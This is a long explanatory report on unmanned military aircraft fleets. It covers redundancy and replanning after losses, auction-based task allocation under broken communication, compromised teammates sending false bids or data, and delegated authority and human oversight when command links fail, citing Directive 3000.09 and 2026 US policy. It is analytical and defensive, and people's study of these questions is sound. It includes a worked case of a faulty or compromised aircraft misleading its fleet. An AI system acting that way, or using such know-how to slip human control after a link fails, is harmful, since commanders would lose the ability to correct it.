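Several small faults can be dangerous together even if the aircraft could tolerate each one alone. Van Beers and colleagues cite the Sriwijaya Air airliner that crashed shortly after take-off in Indonesia in January 2021. They attribute the loss of control to accumulated faults and to control systems that overcompensated and reacted late. The Delft indicator might be useful in such cases because it measures the combined effect on stability without anyone having to identify each fault, but nobody has tested it on an airliner.

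Combined faults also make diagnosis harder. If an aircraft seems to be sliding to the left, the cause may be wind, a damaged wing or false satellite fixes. An adaptive controller that corrects for wing damage that isn't there may steer the aircraft off course. Engineers can test each fault separately, but 20 possible faults make 190 pairs, and the result may depend on which fault comes first. Partial failures add more cases, and Kulkarni and colleagues describe detecting sensors that still work, but less well than they should, as a subject of current research.

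The mission software also needs information about the combined effect. Suppose an aircraft has 50 minutes of fuel at its normal rate and home is 45 minutes away. Damage to a wing increases fuel use by 25 percent, so the fuel will last only 40 minutes and the preset return will fail. If the aircraft has also lost satellite navigation and can estimate its position only to within a kilometre, it cannot rely on finding a small landing strip nearby, and a large open area that its camera can recognise may be a better destination. The planner can choose that option only if it receives the new fuel figure and a realistic estimate of the position error.

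## How a fleet carries on after losing aircraft or contact

When damage or a poor position estimate forces one aircraft to give up its task, others in its fleet may be able to finish it. Commanders can assign the same task to several aircraft before take-off, so that the plan doesn't have to change if one fails (robustness). Alternatively, the fleet can change its plan after a loss and divide the unfinished work among the remaining aircraft (resilience).

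### Nine waypoints and no radio

Gaiewski and colleagues compared the two approaches in their fleet-routing study, funded by the US Army Corps of Engineers. Their simulated fleet has to survey a whole area from one base. The aircraft cannot communicate with each other or the base during flight, so the base gets an aircraft's data only when that aircraft returns. The mission succeeds only if data on every part of the area reach the base.

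The researchers divided an invented map into squares and gave each a probability, of at least 0.001, that an aircraft crossing it will fail. The chance of completing a route is the product of the chances of surviving each square, so even at the minimum risk, an aircraft has only about a 90 percent chance of crossing 100 squares (0.999¹⁰⁰). An aircraft can see everything within five squares. Software found that nine waypoints were enough to cover the map, then worked out the safest paths between them.

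The study tests three strategies. The "efficient" one splits the nine waypoints among the aircraft. The "robust" one sends every aircraft to all nine, in different orders. The "resilient" one also splits the waypoints at first, then sends returning aircraft to fly the routes of those that did not come back, until the data are complete or no aircraft remain.

With three aircraft, the split routes have return probabilities of 0.733, 0.961 and 0.971. All three aircraft have to return, so the chance of success is

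0.733 × 0.961 × 0.971 = 0.684

When every aircraft goes everywhere, the routes are longer and each is riskier than any of the split routes, with return probabilities of 0.712, 0.712 and 0.706. But the mission now fails only if all three aircraft are lost:

1 − (0.288 × 0.288 × 0.294) = 0.976

Resending survivors succeeded in 0.980 of 10,000 simulated missions. The table shows how the number of aircraft affects each strategy.

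| Aircraft | Split the area | Send all everywhere | Resend survivors (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.712 | 0.712 | 0.719 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.917 | 0.913 |
| 3 | 0.684 | 0.976 | 0.980 |
| 4 | 0.668 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 7 | 0.642 | Over 0.999 | Over 0.999 |

Splitting the area among more aircraft is less likely to succeed, because every aircraft has to return. With the other two strategies, each extra aircraft provides another chance to bring back missing data.

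### The saving is in aircraft

The robust and resilient strategies hardly differ in their probability of success, and random variation may explain part of the gap at three aircraft. Under the resilient strategy, all three aircraft return from their split routes on the first attempt with a probability of 0.684. In another 25 percent of missions, only the aircraft on the riskiest route is missing. Both survivors then fly that route, and at least one returns with a probability of 1 − 0.267² = 0.929. Adding the rarer cases gives a calculated probability of success of about 0.977, compared with 0.976 for the robust strategy.

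The strategies differ more in how many aircraft they lose. One waypoint causes most of the risk on this map. An aircraft flying there from the base has an 86 percent chance of arriving, compared with at least 98 percent for every other waypoint. The robust strategy sends all three aircraft past this danger and loses an average of 0.87 of them. The resilient strategy sends only one at first, and the same probabilities imply an average loss of about 0.48.

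The researchers also made ten altered maps by randomly raising or lowering the risk of each square by up to 0.02, but never below the minimum. On the first map, a fleet of six lost an average of 2.50 aircraft with the robust strategy and 0.77 with the resilient one. Both strategies succeeded in more than 99 percent of simulated missions. Fewer aircraft were lost with the resilient strategy on all ten maps.

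The robust strategy needed five or six aircraft to reach a 99 percent chance of success on the altered maps, compared with four on the original. Besides adding random error, the changes tended to raise the risk along the original routes, because those routes ran largely over squares already at the minimum risk.

Gaiewski and colleagues suggest that future work consider a compromise in which several aircraft go only to the riskier waypoints. With four aircraft, two could fly the dangerous route and one could fly each of the other two. The chance of success would be 0.929 × 0.961 × 0.971 = 0.867, well below the 0.993 for sending all four everywhere, because losing either of the single aircraft could still leave a gap in the survey, which the study counts as failure. But the average loss would be about 0.6 aircraft instead of 1.2, which might suit a commander who could accept a small gap.

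### What resending survivors assumes

The resilient strategy allows replanning only at the base, and the simulation assumes that preparing an aircraft for its next flight takes negligible time. In practice, crews have to refuel or recharge it and load a new route. Without radio contact, they also learn of a loss only when an aircraft is overdue.

Suppose a tour of the whole area takes three hours, while flying a split route and preparing an aircraft for another flight take one hour each. If every aircraft returns, the resilient strategy finishes in one hour. One round of resending brings the total to three hours, the same as having every aircraft tour the whole area, and a second round brings it to five. A commander who needs the survey within two hours gets no benefit from resending.

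The simulation also assumes that a route is no more dangerous the second time. Gaiewski and colleagues warn that an enemy may notice aircraft repeating a route and prepare for the next one. If the chance of returning from the dangerous route fell from 0.73 to 0.5 after the first attempt, the resilient strategy's overall chance of success with three aircraft would fall from 0.977 to about 0.93. Survivors in the study repeat the lost aircraft's path, but reaching the missing waypoint by a different route might avoid some of that risk.

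### One cause, several losses

The calculations above treat each aircraft's failure as independent of the others. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several aircraft, such as a storm, contaminated fuel or an error in software they all run. If there is a 5 percent chance that one cause disables all three aircraft, the robust strategy's chance of success falls to

0.95 × 0.976 = 0.927

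Adding more aircraft of the same kind cannot raise the chance of success above 0.95, because a shared cause can make them all fail together. Going from three aircraft to seven would cut the chance of failure from about 1 in 40 to 1 in 5,000 if there were no shared cause, but with one, the chance of failure is still about 1 in 20.

Gaiewski and colleagues try to make failures independent by varying the order and timing of visits. But all the aircraft use the same paths between waypoints, and the second and fourth routes are the first and third flown backwards. Different timing helps against a passing gust, but not against a cable strung across the only way in.

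The mission's chance of success therefore depends on what the map's probabilities mean. A 14 percent risk on the way to the dangerous waypoint could mean that each aircraft separately has a 14 percent chance of being lost, or that there is a 14 percent chance that something there will bring down every aircraft that approaches. In the second case, sending more aircraft cannot raise the mission's chance of success above 86 percent. A planner who multiplies the separate probabilities treats the risks as independent and would miss this limit.

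Wang and colleagues distinguish simple redundancy from diversity, in which the back-ups differ enough to avoid a shared weakness. Suppose a commander has four aircraft, and each design has a 5 percent chance of a fault that disables every aircraft of that design. If all four share a design, the robust strategy succeeds with a probability of 0.943. If they are two pairs of different designs with independent faults, the chance of losing both aircraft in a given pair is about 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.085 = 0.131. The chance of losing both pairs is 0.131², or about 0.017, so the probability of success rises to 0.983.

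Two aircraft designs cost more to buy and maintain than one, and designs that look different may still have much in common. The first American collaborative combat aircraft come in two airframes, but if both run the same supplier's mission software, an error in it could affect the whole fleet.

### Sharing out tasks by auction

Aircraft that can still communicate with one another can change the plan without returning to base. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced a widely used method for this, the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which lets a fleet divide up tasks without a central controller.

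1. **Bid.** Each aircraft scores the tasks by how well it could do them. It adds a task to its own list, called a bundle, if its score beats the highest bid it knows of.
2. **Exchange.** It tells the aircraft within radio range the highest bid it knows of for each task and who made it.
3. **Resolve.** If it learns of a higher bid for a task on its list, it drops that task. It also drops any tasks it added later, because it scored those on the assumption that it would do the first one.
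4. **Repeat.** The aircraft bid again until no list changes.

Suppose aircraft A, B and C must photograph four bridges along a straight river, and each can take at most two. A bid is 100 minus the distance in kilometres from the aircraft's starting point to the bridge.

| Bridge | A, starting at 0 km | B, starting at 28 km | C, starting at 60 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge 1, at 5 km | **95** | 77 | 45 |
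| Bridge 2, at 20 km | 80 | **92** | 60 |
| Bridge 3, at 40 km | 60 | **88** | 80 |
| Bridge 4, at 55 km | 45 | 73 | **95** |

At first each aircraft lists its two best bridges: A lists 1 and 2, B lists 2 and 3, and C lists 4 and 3. After they exchange bids, A gives up bridge 2 and C gives up bridge 3, because B has bid more for both. A and C each have room for another bridge, but neither can outbid B, so the lists stop changing.

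Choi and colleagues proved that the process ends with no task on two lists, provided the scoring meets reasonable conditions. One is that an aircraft's bid for a task must not rise because it has taken on another. Real distances can break this rule, since a remote bridge takes little extra flying to reach once an aircraft is going to its neighbour. *Decentralized Planning for Complex Missions with Dynamic Communication Constraints* (Ponda, Redding and colleagues, 2010) therefore measured distance from the vehicle's starting position, as in the example. In its simulations, this gave plans as efficient as those using the real distance.

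They also give a limit on the number of rounds. It equals the number of radio hops across the network multiplied by either the number of tasks or the number of aircraft times the most tasks each may take, whichever is larger. For the four bridges, the limit is six rounds if all three aircraft hear one another, and twelve if A and C can communicate only through B.

### One aircraft goes silent

Now suppose B crashes just after the auction, before any aircraft has flown far. A and C still hold B's bids of 92 and 88, which would stop them from bidding for bridges 2 and 3. The software therefore needs a rule that deletes an aircraft's bids after a set period of silence. Once A and C apply it, A wins bridge 2 and C wins bridge 3, each with a bid of 80. Each flies 15 km further than planned, and the fleet still photographs all four bridges.

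This recovery depends on spare capacity. If A and C had room for only one bridge each, or too little fuel for the extra 15 km, the auction could not have covered B's tasks. The remaining aircraft also need information about which tasks B had finished. If B photographed bridge 2 but crashed before it could send the picture, another aircraft has to photograph the bridge again.

At first, A cannot distinguish a split network from the loss of other aircraft. Suppose A loses contact with B and C, which are still flying and can communicate with each other. A treats them as lost, deletes their bids and adds bridge 2 to its list, so A and B both photograph that bridge.

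On the other side of the split, B and C assume that A is lost. B's list is full but C's has a free place, so C adds bridge 1 and flies 50 km there from bridge 4, although A has already photographed it. The fleet photographs two bridges twice and flies 65 km more than necessary.

Waiting longer before deleting bids would avoid some of this waste, but it would also delay recovery when an aircraft really has crashed. The right wait depends on the task. Photographing a bridge twice wastes only fuel, but a supply aircraft that delivers twice to one unit may leave another with nothing. Duplicated tasks can also bring two aircraft to the same place. Ponda and colleagues warn that the two aircraft may come within radio range too late to settle the conflict, and could collide.

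### Keeping the network together, or living with the split

Ponda, Huber and colleagues (2010), in *Avoid communication outages in decentralized planning*, call a connected network a key assumption of the bundle algorithm. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *CC-OPI*, explain that the guarantee still holds without constant connection if the links that appear over a limited period would together connect the whole fleet. A fleet that stays in separate groups for most of the mission does not meet even this weaker condition.

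One remedy is for a mission control centre to give each group separate tasks, so that no two groups do the same one. Ponda and colleagues describe two methods. The centre can redistribute the whole task list whenever the plan changes, or it can assign only new tasks, each to the nearest suitable vehicle. The second method needs less communication, but both require the centre to keep up-to-date information on every vehicle, which is difficult when aircraft are out of contact.

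Aircraft can also act as relays. Choi, Ponda and colleagues, in *Ensuring Network Connectivity for Decentralized Planning in Dynamic Environments*, propose "CBBA with Relays", an extension of the algorithm for when communication is limited. In the river example, if B only relayed messages between A and C, those two would have to photograph all four bridges, as they did when B crashed. Liu and Zhang argue that keeping the network connected at all times limits the area rescue aircraft can cover.

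Their own method allows for the fleet staying split. It lowers an aircraft's score for tasks far from its assigned area, so separated aircraft tend to work in different places without having to agree. If the penalty in the example were one extra point per kilometre, C's bid for bridge 1 would drop from 45 to −10, and C would not make the 50 km trip. A's bid for bridge 2 would fall only from 80 to 60, so A would still duplicate B's work there.

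Such a penalty could leave bridge 1 unvisited if A really had crashed. The method therefore removes the penalty when a task becomes urgent and no aircraft appears to be attending to it. It also stops an aircraft that is about to finish a task from abandoning it when it meets a teammate with a higher bid.

In simulations with a radio range of 250 metres, the fleet using the new method completed about 80 percent of its tasks. That was about 7 percentage points more than the bundle algorithm achieved when its aircraft also replanned in flight, and roughly 20 points more than methods that fixed the whole plan before departure. Even with a fully connected network, the older methods exceeded 80 percent by only several points, so much of the unfinished work was probably due to deadlines and distance rather than lost contact. The new method sent more messages and caused some unnecessary travel.

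### When half the messages disappear

Lost messages can disrupt an auction even if the network never splits completely. An asynchronous version of the bundle algorithm lets each aircraft bid when it is ready, rather than in step with the others. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) adapts it further for real-time use.

Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, simulated four ground robots dividing up ten locations before setting off. With perfect communication, the robots reached a stable plan in 98 of 100 cases. When each message had a 50 percent chance of getting lost, they did so in only 9. They found a complete plan without conflicts in 35 of those cases, but most of these plans did not last.

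Two other methods reached a stable plan in all 100 cases, even with half the messages lost. In one, every robot calculates the assignment for the whole team instead of bidding. All the robots in this test started with the same correct information, so they reached the same answer without sending any messages. The perfect score is therefore little evidence of how well the method works when robots have different information.

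Once the robots were moving, their information began to differ, and the disagreement mostly led to extra travel. Averaged over all the degraded conditions, the method without bids led to 1.7 duplicate visits per mission, and the best two methods to about 1.35. The asynchronous bundle algorithm did much better than its failure to reach stable plans would suggest. With it, the robot that travelled furthest went an average of 26.9 steps, only about 10 percent more than with the best method.

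Disagreement may have worse consequences for aircraft. The robots could stop and wait, which a fixed-wing aircraft cannot do, and the simulator never lost the messages that kept the robots from colliding.

### A teammate that gives false information

An enemy who captures an aircraft may learn what it has recorded and how its software works. Gaiewski and colleagues suggest encrypting the recordings so that reading them requires a separate key. Protecting software that has to run during the flight is harder. They propose dividing an image-recognition model into shares that reveal nothing on their own, so that the model runs only when a set number of aircraft are close enough to communicate. If a fleet of six needs four shares, an enemy who captures three aircraft learns nothing about the model, but the three remaining aircraft cannot run it. The researchers have not tested this idea.

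A faulty or compromised aircraft that keeps transmitting can do more damage than one that falls silent. Suppose a fault makes B bid 100 for all four bridges. A and C give up their tasks. The rule for silent aircraft never deletes B's bids, because B is still sending messages, so the fleet may not photograph any of the bridges. Authentication does not help if the false bids come from a genuine member of the fleet.

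The other aircraft can check whether a bid is possible. A correct bid from an aircraft 8 km from bridge 2 cannot exceed 92, so A and C could reject B's bid of 100. They would need to find B's position with their own sensors, because B might misreport that too. They could also reopen a task if no picture arrives in time, but B might send an old picture or falsely report that it has finished.

Comparing a teammate's actions with predictions offers only partial protection. In one method that Lott and Honary tested, robots stop including a teammate in their own planning if it repeatedly departs from their predictions. They still respect its claims to tasks, however, so a false claim would still keep them away from that task. The rule deals with poor predictions and would need changes to handle deception.

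Fleets also combine measurements, and one false value can distort an average. Suppose five aircraft report headwinds of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 60 metres a second, and the last report is false. The average is about 21, but if the software discards the highest and lowest reports, the average of the rest is 12.

This protection depends on how many members are faulty. If two of the five report 60 and the others report 10, 11 and 12, discarding one report from each end leaves an average of about 28. Discarding two from each end leaves 12, which is a correct report. If three report 60, discarding two from each end leaves the false value of 60. This would happen even without enemy involvement if three identical aircraft had the same sensor fault.

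A compromised aircraft may also send conflicting information to different members of its group. Without signatures that prove what each member sent, the group can guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third of its members are faulty. It needs at least four members to tolerate one faulty member and seven to tolerate two.

The network also needs enough links. Suppose eight healthy aircraft form two groups of four, with one radio link between the groups. One group measures a wind of 10 metres a second and the other measures 20. The aircraft at each end of the link receives only one report from the other group. That report is always the most extreme value it receives, so it discards it. The groups never agree, even though none of the aircraft is faulty. If two aircraft in each group could each receive reports from two in the other, they would keep some outside reports and the estimates could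 begin to converge.

Discarding extreme reports can also remove the most valuable one. If nine aircraft rely on a map that shows a bridge and the tenth flies over the river and sees that the bridge is gone, the fleet could discard the tenth's report even though it is correct. The method works for quantities such as wind, which several aircraft can measure at once. To confirm a discovery by one aircraft, the fleet may have to send a second, preferably with a different kind of camera.

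## Authority, commander's intent and the rules for acting alone

An aircraft that finds a bridge missing may have enough fuel to reach a ford upstream, but it also needs permission to leave its assigned area. If the command link is down, someone must have given that permission beforehand. Armies have long had the same problem with officers who are out of reach, and many handle it through mission command.

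### Orders that state a purpose

Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to decide how. The idea is usually traced to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, whose officers could not wait for a messenger on horseback whenever the enemy did something unexpected. A captain might be ordered to hold a bridge "so that the enemy cannot cross the river before dark". If the enemy starts crossing at a ford instead, the captain should move troops there, even though the order was to hold the bridge. The quoted words are the commander's intent, a short statement of a mission's purpose and acceptable end state.

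Since 2021, US Air Force doctrine has described its version of mission command as centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution. A senior air commander sets priorities for the whole force, lower headquarters can take over directing part of it, and crews choose how to carry out their missions. The Air Force expects an enemy to attack the links between its bases and wants units that are cut off to keep flying useful missions.

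A captain acting under mission command relies on knowledge that his orders don't contain. He has trained with his commander, has a fair idea of what she would never accept, and can tell when her purpose no longer makes sense. He also answers for his decisions afterwards. Extending mission command to an aircraft would mean giving its software a purpose and limits instead of a fixed route, and letting it replan within those limits while out of contact. The software has none of the captain's background knowledge unless people supply it.

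### Turning one intent statement into rules

Suppose the commander's intent for a reconnaissance flight is: "I need to know by noon whether lorries can cross the river near the bridge, so I can choose a road for the afternoon convoy. Don't draw attention to our interest in the crossing." Planners might turn it into the following instructions.

| Part | What the planners enter | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
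| Goal | Photograph any place within 5 km of the bridge where lorries are crossing | A usable ford that no lorry happens to be using |
| Priorities | The bridge first, then upstream, then downstream; the answer matters more than the aircraft | The commander might reverse this if the aircraft also carried another unit's recordings |
| Limits | Stay above 500 metres and pass over any point at most twice | Two passes may be harmless over a busy town and conspicuous over an empty valley |
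| Expiry | Permission to leave the assigned area ends at 11:30, and the whole task ends at noon | The convoy may leave early, or its commander may cancel it |
| Return | Go home once the goal is met, at noon, or when fuel falls to a set reserve | Half an answer at 10:30 may be worth more than a full one at noon |

Some of the loss comes from replacing vague words with numbers. If "near the bridge" becomes "within 5 km of the bridge", the software ignores a good crossing at 5.2 km that the captain would have reported. Planners can widen the search area, but then the aircraft spends longer searching and is more likely to draw attention.

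Losing the reason for the task is more serious. The commander wants a road for a convoy, so a ford that leads only to a flooded field is no use to her. The planners could add the convoy to the goal, but the software would then need the weight and width of the lorries, the state of the roads on both banks and some way to judge mud from the air. Adding more of the commander's purpose requires a larger model of the world each time, and somebody has to build it before take-off.

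Following the rules exactly can also defeat the commander's intent. If the aircraft reaches the ford at 11:25 and needs ten minutes to photograph it, its permission runs out at 11:30, halfway through. The captain would finish and explain himself later. Planners could allow any pass that began before 11:30 to continue, but an aircraft that started a 20-minute pass at 11:29 would be outside its area until 11:49, perhaps in airspace somebody else had booked.

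A language model could keep the commander's sentence as text and interpret it during the flight, which might preserve more of the reason behind it. But she cannot see in advance what that interpretation will be. Soldiers deal with this problem by briefing their plan back to the commander in their own words, so that she can catch a misunderstanding before they leave. Planners could similarly test the instructions on a few awkward cases, such as a missing bridge, a ford crowded with refugees or a convoy that leaves early. The commander would then say whether she accepts what the aircraft does in each case, but this would check only the cases that somebody had thought of.

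### Permission for each function

Commanders also need to know what the software can do before they decide how much to leave to it. *Beyond Pixie Dust* (Penney, Olsen and Deptula, 2022), a study from the American air power think tank the Mitchell Institute, argues that the military too often treats autonomy as a magic fix for hard problems. It proposes that pilots describe the behaviour they expect in terms of their own work, so that engineers can turn those descriptions into requirements for software, hardware and data.

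The framework divides the aircraft's functions into three categories. "Core" functions fly and navigate the aircraft, "mission" functions include managing sensors and releasing weapons, and "teaming" functions coordinate it with other aircraft. Each category has five levels of autonomy, so an aircraft could be highly autonomous in navigation while a person makes most mission decisions.

The levels describe what an aircraft can do, however, and a commander may permit less. She may also want finer divisions, because pointing a camera and releasing a weapon both fall under "mission". Delegated authority is permission for the aircraft to take a class of actions without asking again, and it makes sense to grant it separately for each class. For an armed aircraft, one cautious division would be:

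| Function | Permission given in advance | Main danger | If the command link is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | Any route inside agreed airspace | Collision, or crossing a border | Continues until the permission expires |
| Changing sensor tasks | Any subject that serves the stated goal | Dropping a task that mattered more | Continues, with a record of the reason |
| Sharing data | Listed types of data to listed recipients | Spreading an error or a secret | Continues over other links, unless the commander has ordered radio silence |
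| Electronic measures | Listed measures for the aircraft's own protection | Disrupting friendly radios or civilian services | Continues only for self-protection |
| Use of force | None beyond what an operator has approved | Killing the wrong people | No new attack starts |

The permissions get narrower as mistakes become harder to undo. A bad detour wastes fuel, and an aircraft that pointed its camera at the wrong road can point it at the right one later. Nobody can undo a death, or reliably retract a false report once other units have acted on it.

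Sharing data can lead to the use of force. If an unarmed aircraft wrongly labels a friendly lorry as hostile and passes the report on, a unit that trusts the label may fire. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The rules would then cover the reporting aircraft, but they would also cover a great deal of ordinary reconnaissance software, which could slow changes that have little to do with force.

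### Human judgment under Directive 3000.09

The main American rules on autonomy in weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The first version dates from November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2023 edition covers armed aircraft, whether or not a person operates them remotely, but excludes unarmed ones. It therefore does not apply when an unarmed aircraft reroutes itself or chooses what to photograph.

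The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person need not approve every shot. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, though its software may track them, rank them and time the shot. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so a system ordered to attack any tank of a given model is autonomous.

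Most autonomous weapon systems need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from a slightly different group of three before they enter service. The exemptions relevant to unmanned aircraft include systems that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, which can include some electronic attack. A weapon that defends a deployed uncrewed vehicle against equipment is also exempt if an operator supervises it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A provision of the fiscal 2026 defence act, reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration.

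In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original policy, considers one addition to the 2023 edition particularly consequential. An approved weapon needs a new review if a change to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets takes it outside what the officials approved. An air force that replaces the mission software in a fleet of armed, autonomous aircraft may therefore need new approval even if the airframes have not changed.

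### What the directive requires when the link breaks

The directive has no separate rule for lost link. It lists "communications degradation" and jamming only among the things that can cause a weapon to fail, and it requires designers to reduce the probability and consequences of failure to acceptable levels. The 2012 edition did have such a rule, which required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to make sure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapons would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

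The definitions still provide part of that protection. An aircraft that began choosing its own targets when its link failed would have an autonomous mode, and Scharre notes that the 2023 text requires review of any weapon with such a mode unless an exemption applies. Officials could approve the mode, but they could already approve autonomous weapons under the 2012 edition, so omitting the sentence may have less practical effect than it appears to.

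A more general rule also requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator, and without a link it can only end the engagement. The requirement for a limited area is new, and Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But losing the link does not by itself trigger this rule. If officials have approved an autonomous weapon for a certain valley until 3 p.m. and the link fails at 2 p.m., the text does not require the weapon to stop an hour early.

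The exemption for supervised defensive weapons leaves a larger gap. Officials can skip the senior review because these weapons are designed so that operators can stop an engagement. Sailors on a crewed ship can switch the weapon off by hand, but the operator of an uncrewed aircraft needs the command link, and the directive does not specify whether the weapon must stop when that link fails. A revised edition could close the gap with one sentence limiting the exemption to periods when the weapon is supervised.

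Human Rights Watch (2023), in a review written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that the directive doesn't explain what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who decides. It adds that the 2023 edition deleted several references to "control". The department told campaigners that the word had caused confusion about how control differs from judgment. Human Rights Watch also criticises the secrecy around the senior review, because in January 2023 a defence official would not confirm whether any weapon had ever gone through it. It wants a treaty to ban weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, as well as autonomous weapons that target people, neither of which the directive bans outright.

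A practical argument for the directive's vagueness is that no single fixed level of judgment would suit both an operator guarding a ship against missiles, who has seconds to decide, and one watching a road, who has hours. But the vagueness also means that engineers cannot tell from the directive how much judgment is enough, and outsiders cannot tell whether a particular aircraft complies.

### The revision due in 2026

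The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June and gives the deadline as 3 September. No revised version is publicly known, so the January 2023 text remains the best available guide, though the Pentagon could have issued a replacement without publishing it.

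The memorandum will make it awkward to revise the directive's treatment of lost links. It requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action. An operator can do neither while an aircraft is out of contact. The memorandum also requires systems to be steerable, meaning that people can shape their behaviour towards a set of objectives, and planners can do that before take-off. If the new directive allows steering before take-off to substitute for control in flight, aircraft could keep wide authority after a link fails. If it requires both, designers will have to show how someone could correct an aircraft that is out of contact, presumably with onboard monitors and expiry times.

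In a June letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He was concerned about friendly fire and about enemies manipulating hastily fielded systems into causing an incident. An ally might then restrict American access to its bases or airspace, which could affect aircraft that were not involved.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls for updating the rules rather than rebuilding them, while acknowledging that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. This disagreement matters for an aircraft with a broken link because the definition determines whether its designers must ask for senior approval.

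Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for domestic mass surveillance and in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that the technology was not reliable enough for such weapons. The memorandum requires contracts, or other means, to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on. For an unmanned aircraft, this would keep the armed forces in control of what it is authorized to do on its own, but would also remove one outside check on that authority.

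### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon also revised its doctrine on how American forces choose what to attack. Officials approved the new version in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a June Bloomberg News report that NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future contrasts present systems, in which a human starts each action, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This is a shift from a human "in the loop" to a human "on the loop". The chapter adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

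A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The chapter concerns future systems and the official was describing current ones, so the two statements do not strictly contradict each other. But the official's assurance is stronger than the written policy, because Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons after review. Even if a human is always in the loop now, the department could change that practice without breaking its own rules.

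The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use. It says AI-enhanced decisions need unambiguous ethical guidelines but, according to Bloomberg, does not provide them. All of this comes from one news organisation's reading of a document that is unclassified but not publicly available. Doctrine of this kind does not authorise any particular weapon, but it shows that planners expect human monitoring to replace human initiation in some cases. Monitoring depends more heavily on a working link, because the action goes ahead if nobody intervenes.

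### A command for autonomous warfare

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 that he wanted a new four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring the armed forces' scattered drone efforts together, and he set up a team called Project Agincourt to plan it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The planners were to send guidance to the forces by 4 December, consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of that month, and put forward a commander by 7 January 2027.

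In early December 2026 the command was therefore still a plan. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create a combatant command himself if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but that the commander needs Senate confirmation and the special budget and buying powers may need legislation. The memo states that, if Congress does not act, the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers. A Senate committee has proposed a similar body under another name, with its own budget but more limited buying powers. In July, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported the creation of an office for unmanned systems, which already coordinates spending and testing.

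The approved mission is mostly to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems, and it does not settle who may authorise an aircraft to act when its link fails. Still, the command would probably influence the answer through what it buys. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes the planners' promise in October that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems grow. If the exercises count completed missions but not whether aircraft obey a recall or stop when their permission expires, they will favour aircraft that keep going. The planners also want regional commanders to choose their own mix of systems, so an aircraft that moves from Europe to the Pacific might need different permissions there.

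### Britain's wording

Britain's policy differs from the American one but contains a similar uncertainty. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person may provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand. The ministry also said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, whereas the American directive allows officials to approve autonomous weapons.

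The two policies may differ less than they seem to for an aircraft out of contact. If limits set before take-off count as human involvement, a British aircraft operating inside them would not necessarily be "fully autonomous", even with nobody watching. Both governments leave someone to decide what is appropriate, and an engineer cannot tell from either adjective what the aircraft should do 30 seconds after the last message arrives.

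### Delegating before the link fails

Some argue that commanders should grant broad authority before take-off because the link will probably fail when they most need it. An enemy has much more reason to interfere with the link during a battle than at other times, so an aircraft that needs approval for each important step would be least useful in the situation the air force bought it for. The new targeting doctrine's argument about speed supports this view, as does the experience of armies that adopted mission command.

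The trouble is that permission gets old. Suppose a commander authorises an action because no friendly troops are in the valley, and the chance that they enter is about 10 percent an hour. If the changes come at random, the chance that her permission has become wrong after t hours is

1 − e^(−0.1t)

That is about 5 percent after half an hour and 26 percent after three hours. If she will tolerate a chance p of acting on outdated permission, it should expire after

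−ln(1 − p)/0.1 hours

She might accept 25 percent for photographing the valley, which gives nearly three hours, but no more than 1 percent for using force, which gives six minutes. Expiry times can therefore differ greatly between functions even when the valley and the uncertainty are the same, which is a good reason to delegate by function instead of granting the aircraft a general licence.

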